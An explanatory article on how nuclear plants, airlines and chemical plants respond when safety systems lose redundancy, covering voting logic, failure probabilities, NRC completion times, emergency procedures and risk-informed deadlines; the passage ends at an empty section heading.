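# Fixed responses or discretion when a safety system has lost part of its redundancy

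## Redundancy, lost channels and the choice that follows

Redundancy is the provision of several independent means of doing the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. A nuclear reactor has several pressure sensors, an airliner has several flight computers, and a refinery's shutdown system may read three thermometers. When one of these parts breaks or is taken out of service for testing or repair, the plant often keeps running on the rest. Either a rule or a person's judgement then determines whether to carry on, rearrange the remaining equipment, repair the lost part by a deadline, or shut down.

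Each independent path is a channel. An instrument channel usually consists of a sensor, the electronics that compare its reading with a limit, and the wiring that carries the result. A pump with its own valves, power supply and cooling water is also a channel, though nuclear engineers usually call it a train. Independence matters as much as the number of channels, because two pumps that share a power cable will both stop if the cable fails.

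### How a reactor takes a vote

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and publishes model licence conditions for each manufacturer's design, with a commentary explaining the reasons for them. *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, from the 2001 commentary for Combustion Engineering plants, describes a typical protection system. Four identical channels, A to D, measure each quantity that can trigger a trip (an automatic emergency shutdown). When a reading crosses its limit, a switch in that channel changes state. Six relay circuits compare the channels in pairs (AB, AC, AD and so on). If the switches in both channels of any pair have changed state, breakers open and cut the power holding up the control rods, which fall into the core.

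Engineers call this arrangement two-out-of-four voting, because any two of the four channels can shut down the plant. Requiring two votes prevents a single faulty sensor from stopping the plant, and not requiring all four prevents a single dead sensor from blocking a necessary shutdown. Three channels would satisfy the regulations. The fourth is there for convenience, so that technicians can take one out for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

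The design is also fail-safe, which means that common faults push it towards shutdown. The relays carry current in normal operation, so a dead power supply has the same effect as a vote to trip. That protection has limits. A sensor stuck at a normal reading sends no alarm, and a limit that has drifted too high sends one late. (Drift is usually small, according to NRC, and delays the trip more often than it prevents it.)

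Other kinds of protection back up the voting system, such as emergency cooling, the containment building, and push buttons that let an operator open the breakers without using the automatic logic. This layering is called defence in depth. It provides protection if a whole layer fails, whereas redundancy puts several copies inside one layer.

When a safety system has four channels and needs two votes to trip the reactor, it can still do so with two channels silent. This state is partial redundancy. If a third channel goes silent, the result is loss of function, because the remaining channel cannot supply two votes. Loss of function leaves little room for disagreement, since the plant no longer has the protection that its safety analysis assumes. Partial redundancy is a harder case because the plant is still protected, but less well, and how much less depends on what people do about the lost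 channel.

### One lost channel, in numbers

Suppose that each of the four channels has a probability of 0.01 of failing to respond when the plant needs a trip, and suppose for the moment that the failures are independent. The function fails only if three or four channels fail to respond, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million.

Now a technician finds channel D out of order. One response is to bypass it, which removes it from the vote and leaves two-out-of-three. The system then fails if any two of the remaining channels stay silent, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, about 3 in 10,000, or some 75 times the original figure. The alternative is to set channel D to "tripped", so that it votes permanently for shutdown and only one more vote is needed. The system then fails only if all three remaining channels stay silent. The probability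 of that is 0.01³, or 1 in a million, which is lower than it was with all four channels working.

The drawback of tripping a lost channel is that false shutdowns become more likely. Suppose each channel also has a 0.01 chance of sending a false signal during some period of operation, and that the signal persists until someone clears it. With four working channels, the chance that at least two false signals coincide is about 6 in 10,000. Bypassing a channel halves that to 3 in 10,000, because only three channels can still send a false signal. Tripping it raises the chance of a false shutdown to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 in 100, because a false signal from any one of the other three channels now shuts down the plant. A needless shutdown loses electricity and puts the rest of the plant through an abrupt change that other equipment must handle.

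All of this assumes that channels fail independently, but real channels share manufacturers, maintenance crews, rooms and calibration procedures. A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from one shared source. If 5% of channel failures are of this kind and each disables every channel at once, the probability of a common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, and no voting arrangement can reduce it. Independent failures, with a probability of 0.0095 per channel, account for the rest of the system's failure probability.

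| State of the system | Fails to trip, independent failures only | False trip | Fails to trip, with 5% common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four working (two-out-of-four) | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| One bypassed (two-out-of-three) | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 7.7 in 10,000 |
| One tripped (one-out-of-three) | 1 in a million | 3 in 100 | 5.0 in 10,000 |

The common-cause term makes up about 65% of the total in the last column for the bypassed system and over 99% for the other two. Including it also makes the choice between bypass and trip matter less, because bypass is now about one and a half times worse than trip, whereas it looked 300 times worse on independent failures alone.

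The table applies to a channel that technicians removed on purpose. When a channel fails by itself, its failure is also evidence about the others. On the same assumptions, one failure in twenty is shared by all the channels, so until somebody checks, there is a 5% chance that none of the other three would respond. That is a hundred times the shared term in the table. Neither bypass nor trip addresses this risk, but testing the other three channels does, so testing may well be the most useful first response.

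Operating data support the emphasis on shared causes. For NRC's *Reliability Study* of 2002, engineers at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory reviewed about 2,400 events from Combustion Engineering plants between 1984 and 1998. They estimated the mean probability that the protection system would fail on demand at 6.5 to 7.5 in a million, depending on the design, with uncertainty bounds of roughly 1 to 19 in a million. The actual systems were therefore far more reliable than the round numbers in the example implied, but common-cause failures still accounted for about 99% of the estimated failure probability. The largest contributions came from the trip relays and the mechanical parts of the breakers, which act after the vote, so the setting of one sensor channel probably affects only a small part of the whole risk.

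In the same study, some 80% of common-cause events across all manufacturers' designs came from ordinary wear or from components out of specification, and these were typically degraded states, not complete failures. The 5% in the example is too pessimistic in that respect, because it assumes that any shared failure is complete. The engineers also calculated the effect of an operator pressing the manual trip button, assuming a 1% chance that the operator would fail to do so. This cut the failure probability by 13% in one design and by up to 78% in others. The result shows how much a dependable operator would help, but because the 1% is assumed, it is not evidence of how dependable operators are.

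### Limiting conditions and the clock

American law covers lost channels through limiting conditions for operation, which eCFR's *Technical specifications* (the online text of the federal regulation) defines as the "lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". When a reactor falls below that level, its owner must shut it down or take a remedial action that the licence permits. Each such step is called a required action in the licence and has a completion time, the time allowed for finishing it. An older term for completion time is allowed outage time.

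When a single channel is lost in the Combustion Engineering system, the model conditions give the crew 1 hour to restore, bypass or trip it. Within 48 hours (a typical value, which individual plants may replace), they must restore or trip it. If they miss the deadline, they have 6 hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, where the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot.

For the first two days, NRC prefers bypass because no single further fault can then shut the plant by mistake, and a valid signal still gets through. After two days it requires trip, on the ground that a common-cause failure of dependent channels can then no longer prevent a shutdown. That is true if the shared fault silences two of the remaining three channels, but not if it silences all three. NRC allows the 48 hours because operating experience indicates that a second *random* failure in so short a time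 is improbable, but its reason for not allowing longer is the risk of shared failures. This does not make the rule a bad one, but it reflects a judgement about how to weigh false trips against missed trips, and someone else could have weighed them differently.

When two channels are lost, the conditions give the crew less discretion. Within an hour, the crew must bypass one and trip the other, so that either of the two healthy channels can shut down the plant. In the example, ignoring common causes, if the second failed channel were left untripped, both healthy channels would have to respond, and the chance of failure would be 2 in 100. Tripping it reduces that to 1 in 10,000.

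The same pattern applies to pumps. A worked example in NRC's *Combustion Engineering STS*, the 2021 edition of the model conditions, allows 7 days to repair one failed pump. If a second pump fails during that time, a general shutdown rule applies at once, and the first pump's 7 days keep running. NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all American power-reactor licensees, asked every plant to adopt general rules of this kind, which the model conditions already contained. The letter calls the repair time "a temporary relaxation" of the single failure criterion, the requirement that no one failure may defeat a safety function. The agency explained that there are too many combinations of lost equipment for a licence to list a response to each, so a general rule covers the combinations not listed. If both containment spray systems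 are out, for example, a pressurised-water reactor must reach hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown within the next 6, and cold shutdown within another 30.

Fixed time limits also have gaps. If equipment in two linked systems fails and returns to service in a certain order, a plant can move from one permitted condition to another indefinitely without ever having all of that equipment in service. The NRC acknowledges this in its worked examples and requires plants to set administrative limits on the total time spent in these conditions.

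The length of a completion time matters because risk builds up with exposure, and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the method for adding it up. PRA multiplies the frequencies of events that could start an accident by the probabilities that the protective systems fail. For a plant that needs one trip a year, counting only independent failures, the chance of a missed trip is 4 in a million over a year with every channel working. Bypassing a channel for 48 hours adds about 1.6 in a million, equal to about five months of ordinary risk. When the 5% common-cause share is included, the ordinary yearly figure is already 5 in 10,000, and the same two days add only 0.3% to it.

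Other systems can still prevent core damage after a missed trip, so a full PRA follows each chain of events through those systems and sums the frequencies of the chains that end in core damage. The sum is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year for a given plant configuration. It rises when equipment is out of service, so a repair deadline can be calculated from the plant's current state. NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, the agency's template for approving programmes that use this method, caps the calculated deadline at 30 days. A note in it also rules out the method for certain equipment once every required channel is lost.

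### Whether, when and what

When a channel is lost, operators may have discretion over whether to respond, when to respond, or what to do, and a rule can remove one of these while leaving the others. The model licence leaves almost no discretion over whether to respond once a channel counts as inoperable. But the completion time normally starts when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant no longer meets the limiting condition, so even the strictest rule normally begins with a human judgement. The crew can still choose when to act within the deadline. If it has 48 hours, it can start the repair at once or wait for the day shift. It has few options for a sensor channel, which it can restore, bypass or trip. It has more for a pump, because it may also choose how to protect the pump that still works, which other maintenance to postpone, and whether to shut down early.

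There are four positions on who or what should hold this authority. Advocates of fixed responses want a rule, written before the failure, to determine both the action and the deadline. Advocates of risk-informed completion times would keep the required actions but calculate the deadline from the plant's current configuration. Defenders of operator discretion would let the licensed crew choose the response, including one that the written rule does not cover. The newest proposal would give that choice to an AI agent, a system that selects and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal.

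## The case for fixed responses

The main supporters of fixed responses are regulators, the engineers who write emergency procedures, and functional-safety engineers, who design automatic protection for chemical plants and similar sites. They want the response to a lost channel to be chosen in advance by people who have time and data and are not under pressure to keep a plant running. The crew on shift then carries it out. Supporters argue that an adequate rule, if crews follow it reliably, does less harm over many plants and many years than choices made under stress, though few of them would say that a rule picks the best action every time.

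### How an action table works

Each row of a fixed action table lists a condition, such as "one pump inoperable", with its required action and completion time. Another row covers missed deadlines, usually by requiring a shutdown. In the NRC's model conditions for Westinghouse reactors, a crew that has not repaired a pump within the 7 days allowed must reach hot standby within 6 hours and cold shutdown within 36. Both time limits start at the same moment, so a crew that reaches hot standby in 3 hours has 33 left to reach cold shutdown. If the crew repairs the pump during the shutdown, it may stop the shutdown.

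The control rods provide a fuller example. They are redundant in that the core must have enough margin to shut down even if the most effective rod stays out. When one rod is out of line with its group, the crew follows a fixed schedule and doesn't have to work out how serious the misalignment is. It has 1 hour either to confirm that the margin still exists or to start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons. Within 2 hours it must cut power to 75% or less. It must then recheck the margin every 12 hours and repeat certain core measurements within 72 hours. Within 5 days the plant must re-evaluate its safety analyses and confirm that they still hold. If a second rod goes out of line, the reactor must be in hot standby within 6 hours.

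Some rows leave a choice, but only among listed options. In one worked example, a crew with a channel out of service may either repeat a specified test every 8 hours or reduce power to half within 8 hours.

The rules also limit how far a crew can extend a deadline when failures overlap. Suppose that one pump fails, a second fails six days later, and the crew quickly repairs the first. The deadline for the second pump is 7 days after its own failure or 24 hours after the original 7-day deadline, whichever comes sooner, so the crew has two days from the second failure.

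The general shutdown rule covers any condition not listed in the table, so crews have a written response for every combination of lost equipment, including combinations that nobody foresaw when writing the table.

### Aircraft and chemical plants

Airlines work from a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that everything affecting airworthiness must work unless the list makes an exception. If a broken item is not on the list, the aircraft is not airworthy and may not fly.

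Each entry in an airline's minimum equipment list gives the number of items installed, the number that must work for departure, and any conditions. For example, an aircraft can leave without working de-icing equipment if the flight will avoid icing, or without a landing light if it will fly only by day. Some entries also require a mechanic or the flight crew to carry out a set procedure first. FAA specialists develop a master list for each aircraft type from the manufacturer's proposal. The airline then writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser, and an FAA inspector must approve every change before it takes effect.

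Every entry also has a repair category with a time limit. Bentley (2017), writing for an aviation training firm, describes two categories. Category B allows three consecutive calendar days, not counting the day of discovery, so an airline that logs a fault on Monday has until the end of Thursday. Category A has no standard interval. Each entry has its own limit, which may be a number of flights or flying hours.

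A rule that automatically forbids operation is easier to defend for aircraft than for reactors. The aviation rule covers only the time before the pilot applies power for take-off, when an aircraft with an unlisted fault can stay where it is. A reactor takes hours to reach its safe state, and shutting it down puts demands on other equipment.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, fixes less of the response in advance. It applies to safety instrumented functions, each of which is a set of sensors, logic and valves that prevents one hazard. When the operating company knows that a function has a dangerous fault, or has bypassed part of it, the company must put compensating measures in place, which are planned, documented and temporary ways of managing the risk. One such measure might be to have an operator watch a second pressure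 gauge and close a valve by hand at a stated reading. If the measures cannot keep the process safe, the company must bring it to a safe state.

Under the standard, each company sets the maximum repair time for its own equipment, rather than following a common limit like the 7 days for a pump. The company has to justify the measures with a hazard analysis. The operator on shift still has little discretion, because the plan is written before the fault occurs. But two refineries with identical valves may have quite different plans, whereas two reactors under the same model conditions would start from the same table.

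| | American reactor | American airliner | Process plant under IEC 61511 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the response is written | Plant's licence | Airline's approved list | Company's documented plan |
| Who sets the time limit | Regulator, in the licence | Regulator, by repair category | Company |
| What happens if the written response is missing or inadequate | Shut down | Do not take off | Bring the process to a safe state |

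### Emergency procedures without a diagnosis

These tables apply while the plant is running normally. Once an accident begins, a reactor crew uses its emergency operating procedures, which are the most ambitious attempt to fix responses in advance.

Before 1979 these procedures were event-based. Each covered one type of accident, and the crew had to identify the accident to choose the right one. In March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained through it. A high water-level reading led the operators to believe that the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the core melted. Event-based procedures were little help to a crew that had misidentified the event. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, later concluded that no operator should ever face a situation that an engineer has not analysed beforehand,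 as Massaiu (2016) recounts in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, a review of simulator studies from Norway's Halden laboratory.

The industry replaced event-based procedures with symptom-based ones, which start from instrument readings rather than the event that caused them. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for inspectors, the new procedures cover a much wider range of physically possible accidents, including some more severe than those the plants were designed for. They can do this because many faults, alone or combined, threaten only a handful of safety functions. For example, a failed pump, a closed valve or a loss of power can each stop water from reaching the steam generators. The reactor then loses its main route for removing heat, so one procedure for restoring heat removal can cover all three faults.

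*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes how crews use the procedures. After the reactor trips, the crew takes them out and works through them step by step. The steps specify which reading to check, how to interpret it and what to do, and the result can send the crew to a different procedure. Alongside the main text, foldout pages list criteria the crew must watch for throughout a procedure, such as a pressure at which to start emergency cooling. Status trees, which are decision diagrams for checking the critical safety functions, also accompany the text and show the crew which threat to deal with first.

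The owners of Westinghouse reactors maintain the procedures that most pressurised-water reactors in the world use. Their guidance still uses the word "diagnosis", but defines it as directing the operator to the right guideline. According to the passage that Massaiu quotes, this "does not require identification of the cause (event) of the symptoms". A crew that follows the procedures correctly can therefore restore cooling without learning what failed.

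### Why take the choice away

The first argument for fixed responses is that a crew with a wrong diagnosis may take an action that makes matters worse, which safety analysts call an error of commission. Three Mile Island is the standard example. Roth and colleagues observed the underlying problem of misdiagnosis in training simulators, where they gave crews at two American plants accidents with extra complications. In each scenario, about 10% of the crews failed to identify the fault. The researchers judged that the procedures would still have eventually led those crews to actions that protected the core.

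One of their scenarios shows how hard it is to tell a good departure from procedure from a bad one. After restoring the water supply to the steam generators, crews returned to a procedure that included steps for starting a safety system. Most crews rightly skipped steps that did not fit the situation, because some of these would have cut off the water again. But two crews decided against starting the safety system because they attributed their readings to the plant cooling, when a valve was actually leaking. They used the same kind of reasoning as the other crews and were presumably no less confident in it.

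Designers of automatic systems have reached a similar conclusion. Under international guidance, automatic safety systems should handle foreseen accidents alone for the first 30 minutes. Lackman and Söderlund (2013), in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, explain that this gives operators time to follow events, so they don't jump to conclusions and intervene wrongly. They add that after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry tended to reduce operators' ability to stop automatic safety functions. As their title suggests, they think the human role deserves more credit.

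Fixed responses also treat plants alike. Crews differ in skill, and Roth and colleagues found that they varied in how readily they noticed symptoms and looked for explanations. People who live near a reactor cannot choose which crew is on shift, so good judgement on average does little for them if the weakest crew is much worse. A rule limits how much worse that crew's response can be. The aviation master list sets a similar limit for airlines, because a carrier with poor engineers cannot write itself a looser list.

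Fixed responses can also save time, because a crew can compare a reading with a written limit faster than it can debate what to do. In another of Roth and colleagues' scenarios, a note in the procedure allowed crews to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise they had this discretion, and the majority waited until conditions had worsened enough to meet a criterion with more explicit guidance. An advocate of fixed rules would say that the note should have included a number. The speed argument is weak as a general claim about emergencies, though, because Massaiu reports no consistent difference in response times between stricter and looser crews. It is more convincing for automatic actions, which don't require the crew to read anything.

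A fixed response can also be checked before anyone needs it. Engineers can run it on a simulator and calculate its effects, and a regulator can review it. Afterwards, an inspector can establish whether the crew did what the text required. NRC inspectors give heavy weight to following procedures when they evaluate operators. Fixed responses also help with risk calculations, because an analyst who knows what a crew will do can estimate how often it will fail. Massaiu describes an international exercise in which many analysts assumed strict compliance when they predicted how crews would behave. The assumption held up to a point in familiar accidents, but when there were extra faults the crews made their own decisions and the predictions were wrong. The exercise supports the case for fixed responses only in part, because it shows that improvisation makes behaviour harder to predict, but also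 that a written rule does not guarantee the behaviour the analyst has assumed.

The last argument is that fixed responses keep financial pressure out of the decision. A shift manager who shuts down a reactor over one failed pump incurs a large, certain cost to avoid an accident that probably would not have happened. Even after a hundred such shutdowns, the manager may never see any benefit. The manager will be tempted to wait another day, and so will the managers above. If the licence already sets the deadline, the shift manager does not have to decide how long to wait, and the people who set the deadline had no stake in that week's output. The FAA rule works in the same way for a captain whose passengers are already on board.

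Commercial pressure cannot change a fixed deadline, but it can still affect the senior operator's judgement that is normally needed to start the clock, for example when a pump is vibrating but has not yet failed a test.

### Cases that no table foresees

The obvious objection to fixed responses is that situations arise that the procedure writers did not foresee. Massaiu cites a March 1993 accident at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, in which a steam generator tube ruptured and reactor coolant leaked into the steam system. The procedure relied on radiation alarms to identify such a rupture, but twice the monitors were not in alarm when the crew reached the relevant step. The crew's training in strict compliance reinforced its decision not to go back and repeat the check. The operators had worked out what had happened, and eventually they moved on their own initiative to another written procedure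 that gave them another chance to identify the rupture. By then the monitors showed it, and the crew brought the plant to a safe state.

Roth and colleagues set out three views of what procedures are for, and Massaiu develops them by asking what each implies when a crew departs from the text:

- *Full coverage.* Procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency. If a crew had to improvise, the text has a gap, and the remedy is to rewrite it.
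- *Sufficient coverage.* Procedures cannot cover every contingency in detail, but strict use still prevents core damage. Improvisation is undesirable because it could make the accident worse, and the remedy is to retrain the crew to follow the text more closely.
- *Knowledgeable use.* Procedures are a systematic approach whose intent operators can achieve only by using their own knowledge. The remedy is to train them to make better decisions where the text runs out.

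Full coverage and sufficient coverage both support fixed responses, and they answer the objection differently. Knowledgeable use belongs to the defenders of operator discretion.

On the full-coverage view, an unforeseen case is a reason to improve the rule. Some gaps are easy to close. In one of the simulated accidents, the procedure told crews to find and isolate a leak without telling them how, and Roth and colleagues agree that its writers could simply add the instructions. In another, the right instructions existed, but several crews could not reach them by following the text, because the symptoms appeared after those crews had passed the steps that checked for them. To close gaps like this one or the one at Palo Verde, writers would have to foresee the timing of each accident as well as its causes. The writers do not claim to be able to do this, and Roth and colleagues found three places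 in their scenarios where the procedures or their background documents explicitly left the decision to the operators.

Full coverage is much more plausible for action tables, because a table can end in a default. A running reactor with an unlisted combination of faults can shut down, and a parked aircraft can stay parked. After an accident, the reactor has normally shut down already, so shutting down can't be the default for cases the writers missed. Its fuel still produces heat, which someone has to remove with whatever equipment works. Probably the most important limit on the case for fixed responses is that they can fully cover a lost channel in normal operation but not an accident that follows.

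The sufficient-coverage view does not require procedures to cover every situation. Its holders accept that following procedures strictly will sometimes be slow or clumsy, but argue that this does less harm than the occasional disastrous improvisation. American law lets crews depart from licence conditions in an emergency, so the dispute is over how readily they should. According to Roth and colleagues, the sufficient-coverage view underlies the design of the emergency procedures and is why crews are required to follow them to the letter. Their results did not contradict it, since in both types of accident they simulated, strict use would eventually have led the crew to actions that prevented severe core damage.

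They also found that conditions would have deteriorated significantly before a crew following the procedure reached those actions, and they object that deterioration itself adds risk. Massaiu goes further, reporting that crews that followed procedures more strictly performed worse in the Halden simulator. A defender of fixed responses can reply that a delay within a tested procedure has a known end, whereas an improvised action may not. That reply depends on the equipment for the later steps still working when the crew reaches them. There is a good chance of this in a plant with all its pump trains available, but if one of two trains is already lost, a single further failure during the delay could leave the crew without a pump to carry out the correct instruction.

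## The case for time limits calculated from risk

A crew with a broken pump gets the same 7 days to repair it whether the rest of the plant is healthy or a backup generator is also out of service. The engineers who chose that limit could not know what other equipment would be out of service when the pump failed. Advocates of risk-informed completion times (RICTs) want plant staff to calculate the limit at the time of the failure. They accept most of what defenders of fixed rules ask for, including the written list of conditions, the required actions and the shutdown at the end, but disagree about the number of days.

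Supporters of calculated limits can fairly point out that nobody calculated the existing ones for a particular plant on a particular day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributes them to operating experience, insights from risk studies and engineering judgement. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC encouraged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in regulation, partly to remove unnecessary conservatism. PRA goes further than the single failure criterion because it covers combinations of failures and weights them by probability.

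Advocates can also argue that stopping a reactor has risks of its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missing component adds 5 in 100,000 a year to the core damage frequency, and that an abrupt shutdown and restart carries a 1 in a million chance of core damage. Each extra day of running without the component adds about 1.4 in 10 million to the chance of core damage, so the shutdown and restart would be about as dangerous as another week of running. A short fixed deadline could therefore increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. The RICT method doesn't make this comparison, since its limits count only the risk of continuing to run.

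### From front stop to back stop

The method comes from NEI 06-09-A, guidelines written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association, and approved by the NRC with conditions. A plant that adopts the method keeps its fixed completion time, now called the front stop, and gains a second option. In the model licence text for one failed pump train, the crew must restore the train within 7 days or within the time allowed under the RICT programme. The time allowed under the programme can never exceed 30 days, a limit called the back stop.

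If the crew expects to finish within the 7-day front stop, it does not need to use the programme. Otherwise, plant staff calculate a risk-informed completion time (RICT) based on everything out of service at that moment, including equipment outside the safety systems that affects the risk. The RICT starts when the crew declares the train inoperable, so a 20-day RICT gives the crew 13 days beyond the front stop.

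To find the RICT, the staff compare two runs of the plant's PRA. One assumes that nothing is out for testing or maintenance, and the other uses the actual configuration. The difference between the two core damage frequencies is the added frequency, and the formula is:

RICT in years = 0.00001 ÷ added core damage frequency per year

The 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, is the largest addition to the probability of core damage that the programme accepts from one such period. The staff repeat the calculation for large early releases, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. The limit there is 1 in a million, and whichever calculation gives the shorter time sets the deadline. NRC lists these thresholds along with several others:

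| Threshold | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management actions are due | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| The RICT expires | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| The plant may not enter the configuration voluntarily | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Most that the whole programme may add | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

The first two rows are probabilities that build up over time, and the others are yearly frequencies. The plant's core damage frequency from all causes must also stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

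Risk management actions are compensatory responses that plant staff choose to suit the configuration. Staff might postpone work on other equipment, speed up the repair or move a risky test to another week. If they expect the risk from planned maintenance to pass the threshold, they must take these actions at the earliest appropriate time and not wait for the risk to build up.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it gives no credit for repairing inoperable equipment. NRC's *Comments on April 2006 RMTS Guidance Document* asked for an explicit rule on this while the industry was drafting the guidelines, and the drafters agreed. The PRA therefore treats a pump as broken even if a mechanic is an hour from finishing the repair. It can, however, give credit for what a damaged train can still do. If a pump fails its licence test but can still deliver enough water to prevent core damage,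 the staff may call it "PRA functional" and obtain a longer RICT.

The staff must recalculate the RICT when the plant's configuration changes during a repair. They must do this before a planned change, such as taking another pump out for maintenance. After an unplanned failure, they have 12 hours to do it, or the fixed completion time if that is shorter. They may skip the recalculation if the change lowers the risk and would only lengthen the RICT.

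### A deadline that moves

Suppose one pump train fails, raising the core damage frequency by 0.00018 a year. Dividing 0.00001 by 0.00018 gives 0.056 years, or about 20 days. Risk management actions are due at a tenth of that, about 2 days, well before the 7-day front stop.

On day 5, something else breaks and the added frequency rises to 5.8 in 10,000 a year. The plant has already used about 2.5 in a million of its allowed 10 in a million. At the higher rate, the remaining 7.5 in a million lasts another 4.7 days, so the deadline for the pump moves from day 20 to between day 9 and day 10. Under a fixed rule, the first deadline would normally not change.

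A less important component might add only 5 in 100,000 a year. The formula gives 73 days, and the backstop cuts this to 30.

| Configuration | Added core damage frequency | Risk management actions due | Formula gives | Crew may take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One train out | 1.8 in 10,000 a year | 2 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Same, with a second fault on day 5 | 5.8 in 10,000 a year | Already due | 9.7 days | 9.7 days |
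| Less important component out | 5 in 100,000 a year | 7 days | 73 days | 30 days |
| More important component out | 8 in 10,000 a year | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 7 days |

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the advocates' case. Under the model text, the RICT is an alternative to the front stop, so a crew can still take the full 7 days when the formula would allow only 4.6. By then the plant would have accumulated a risk of about 1.5 in 100,000, which is 50% above the programme's own limit. If the calculation is good enough to lengthen a deadline, it is hard to see why it should not also shorten one. A separate regulation, the Maintenance Rule, requires plants to assess and manage the extra risk of maintenance at any time, but it does not change the 7-day limit.

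The 12 hours allowed for recalculation matter less. If the second fault in the example came on day 19 instead of day 5, the remaining allowance would be only nine and a half hours. A crew that took all 12 hours to recalculate would learn that its deadline had passed two and a half hours earlier. The extra exposure is less than 2% of the limit, so the delay is tolerable as long as the crew then acts on the result.

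The programme also limits the total risk from time spent beyond front stops, which staff must add up over 52 weeks. In the 20-day example, days 8 to 20 contribute about 6.5 in a million, and a second such period in the same year would put the plant over the limit.

### What the calculation cannot change

When a RICT expires, the crew must shut the reactor down on the same schedule it would have followed after 7 days. The same applies if a recalculation gives a time that has already passed. The programme changes only the deadline for the required action, not the level of performance the licence demands of the equipment.

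The programme also covers only part of the licence. The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group, proposes changes to the model licence conditions. A draft of its *Provide Risk Informed Extended Completion Times* excludes several actions, including any due "immediately", any that already has 30 days or more, and the final shutdown. In pressurised-water reactors, the conditions on control rods and on the distribution of power in the core are also excluded, so a crew with a misaligned rod still follows the fixed schedule.

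For instrument channels, the proposal excludes actions that put a channel in bypass but includes some that require a crew to trip it. This could affect the four-channel system described earlier, where the crew may bypass a failed channel for 48 hours before restoring or tripping it. If a plant obtained a RICT for restoring or tripping the channel, it could stay in bypass for up to 30 days. With the earlier example's figures for independent failures, 30 days in bypass would add 15 times as much risk of a missed trip as 48 hours would. When common-cause failures are included, the 30 days would add only about 4% to the ordinary yearly risk. An advocate would say that the crew should make this sort of comparison, and a critic would point out that the result depends heavily on the figure for common-cause failures.

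A plant cannot use the programme after a loss of function, which TSTF defines as a state in which the plant could not perform a safety function assumed in its accident analysis, even if nothing else failed. A RICT can therefore be available when one of two trains is broken, but not when both are. TSTF is stricter about emergency diesel generators. It treats the loss of both as a loss of function, even though the electricity grid can still supply the safety equipment, because the accident analysis often assumes that the grid has failed.

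Instrument and control systems have a further condition. In NRC's model evaluation, the plant's owner states that at least one redundant or diverse means of performing the safety function will remain available throughout the RICT. That may be another automatic system or manual action, so a reactor could run for up to 30 days with weakened automatic protection partly because an operator can perform the function manually. Where the PRA takes credit for such an action, the plant must write it into its procedures and model the chance of human error. The case for the extension then depends on the estimate of how reliably crews perform the action, which analysts have to get from sources such as simulator studies.

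### South Texas and after

According to NRC's *Risk Management Technical Specifications*, the agency had been approving changes to licence conditions partly on the basis of PRA since the mid-1980s. Those earlier changes could replace one fixed number with another. *Risk-Managed Technical Specification (RMTS) Guidelines* (2003), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, offered plants a framework for replacing part of the conventional conditions. NEI then built its method on guidance that plants already used under the Maintenance Rule, and described replacing a static completion time with a flexible one as a logical extension of that guidance.

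The NRC approved the method in May 2007, and the South Texas Project plant became the first to use it that July. In March 2012, the agency made a standard application, TSTF-505, Revision 1, available to other plants.

In November 2016 NRC suspended its approval of that version. When plants applied to use it, the agency's reviewers found that the application and many of the proposed licence changes left out limits and conditions NRC had attached in 2007. According to TSTF, the model evaluation also repeated the agency's earlier statements about defence in depth and safety margins without applying those conditions. Loss of function was a central difficulty. The underlying guidelines discuss using a RICT after an unplanned loss of every required train, provided that at least one is still PRA functional. Under that approach, a plant with no train that met its licence could keep running because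 its PRA showed that a damaged one would probably work.

Revision 2, dated July 2018, leaves out loss-of-function conditions. A plant that wants to include them needs further analysis and controls. Some plants may still have them, since NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), the current instructions for inspectors, includes a note for plants whose RICT conditions cover loss of function. Inspectors at those plants are to check that the equipment meets the additional constraints in the licence.

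Either side can cite the suspension. The standard application left the boundary at loss of function unclear for more than four years before NRC acted, as critics of flexible rules would expect. But NRC's staff noticed the problem while reviewing individual applications and stopped the approvals until they had fixed it.

A later change, TSTF-591, gives plants more freedom over the PRA itself. Under Revision 2, a plant needs NRC's prior approval for any PRA method not already accepted for the programme. The proposal evaluated in NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* lets a plant use a newly developed method to calculate a RICT without that approval, once independent experts have reviewed the method and closed all their findings and the plant has sent NRC a report. A plant still needs prior approval to change how it assesses a whole class of hazard, such as fire or earthquakes.

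### When the second pump may have the same fault

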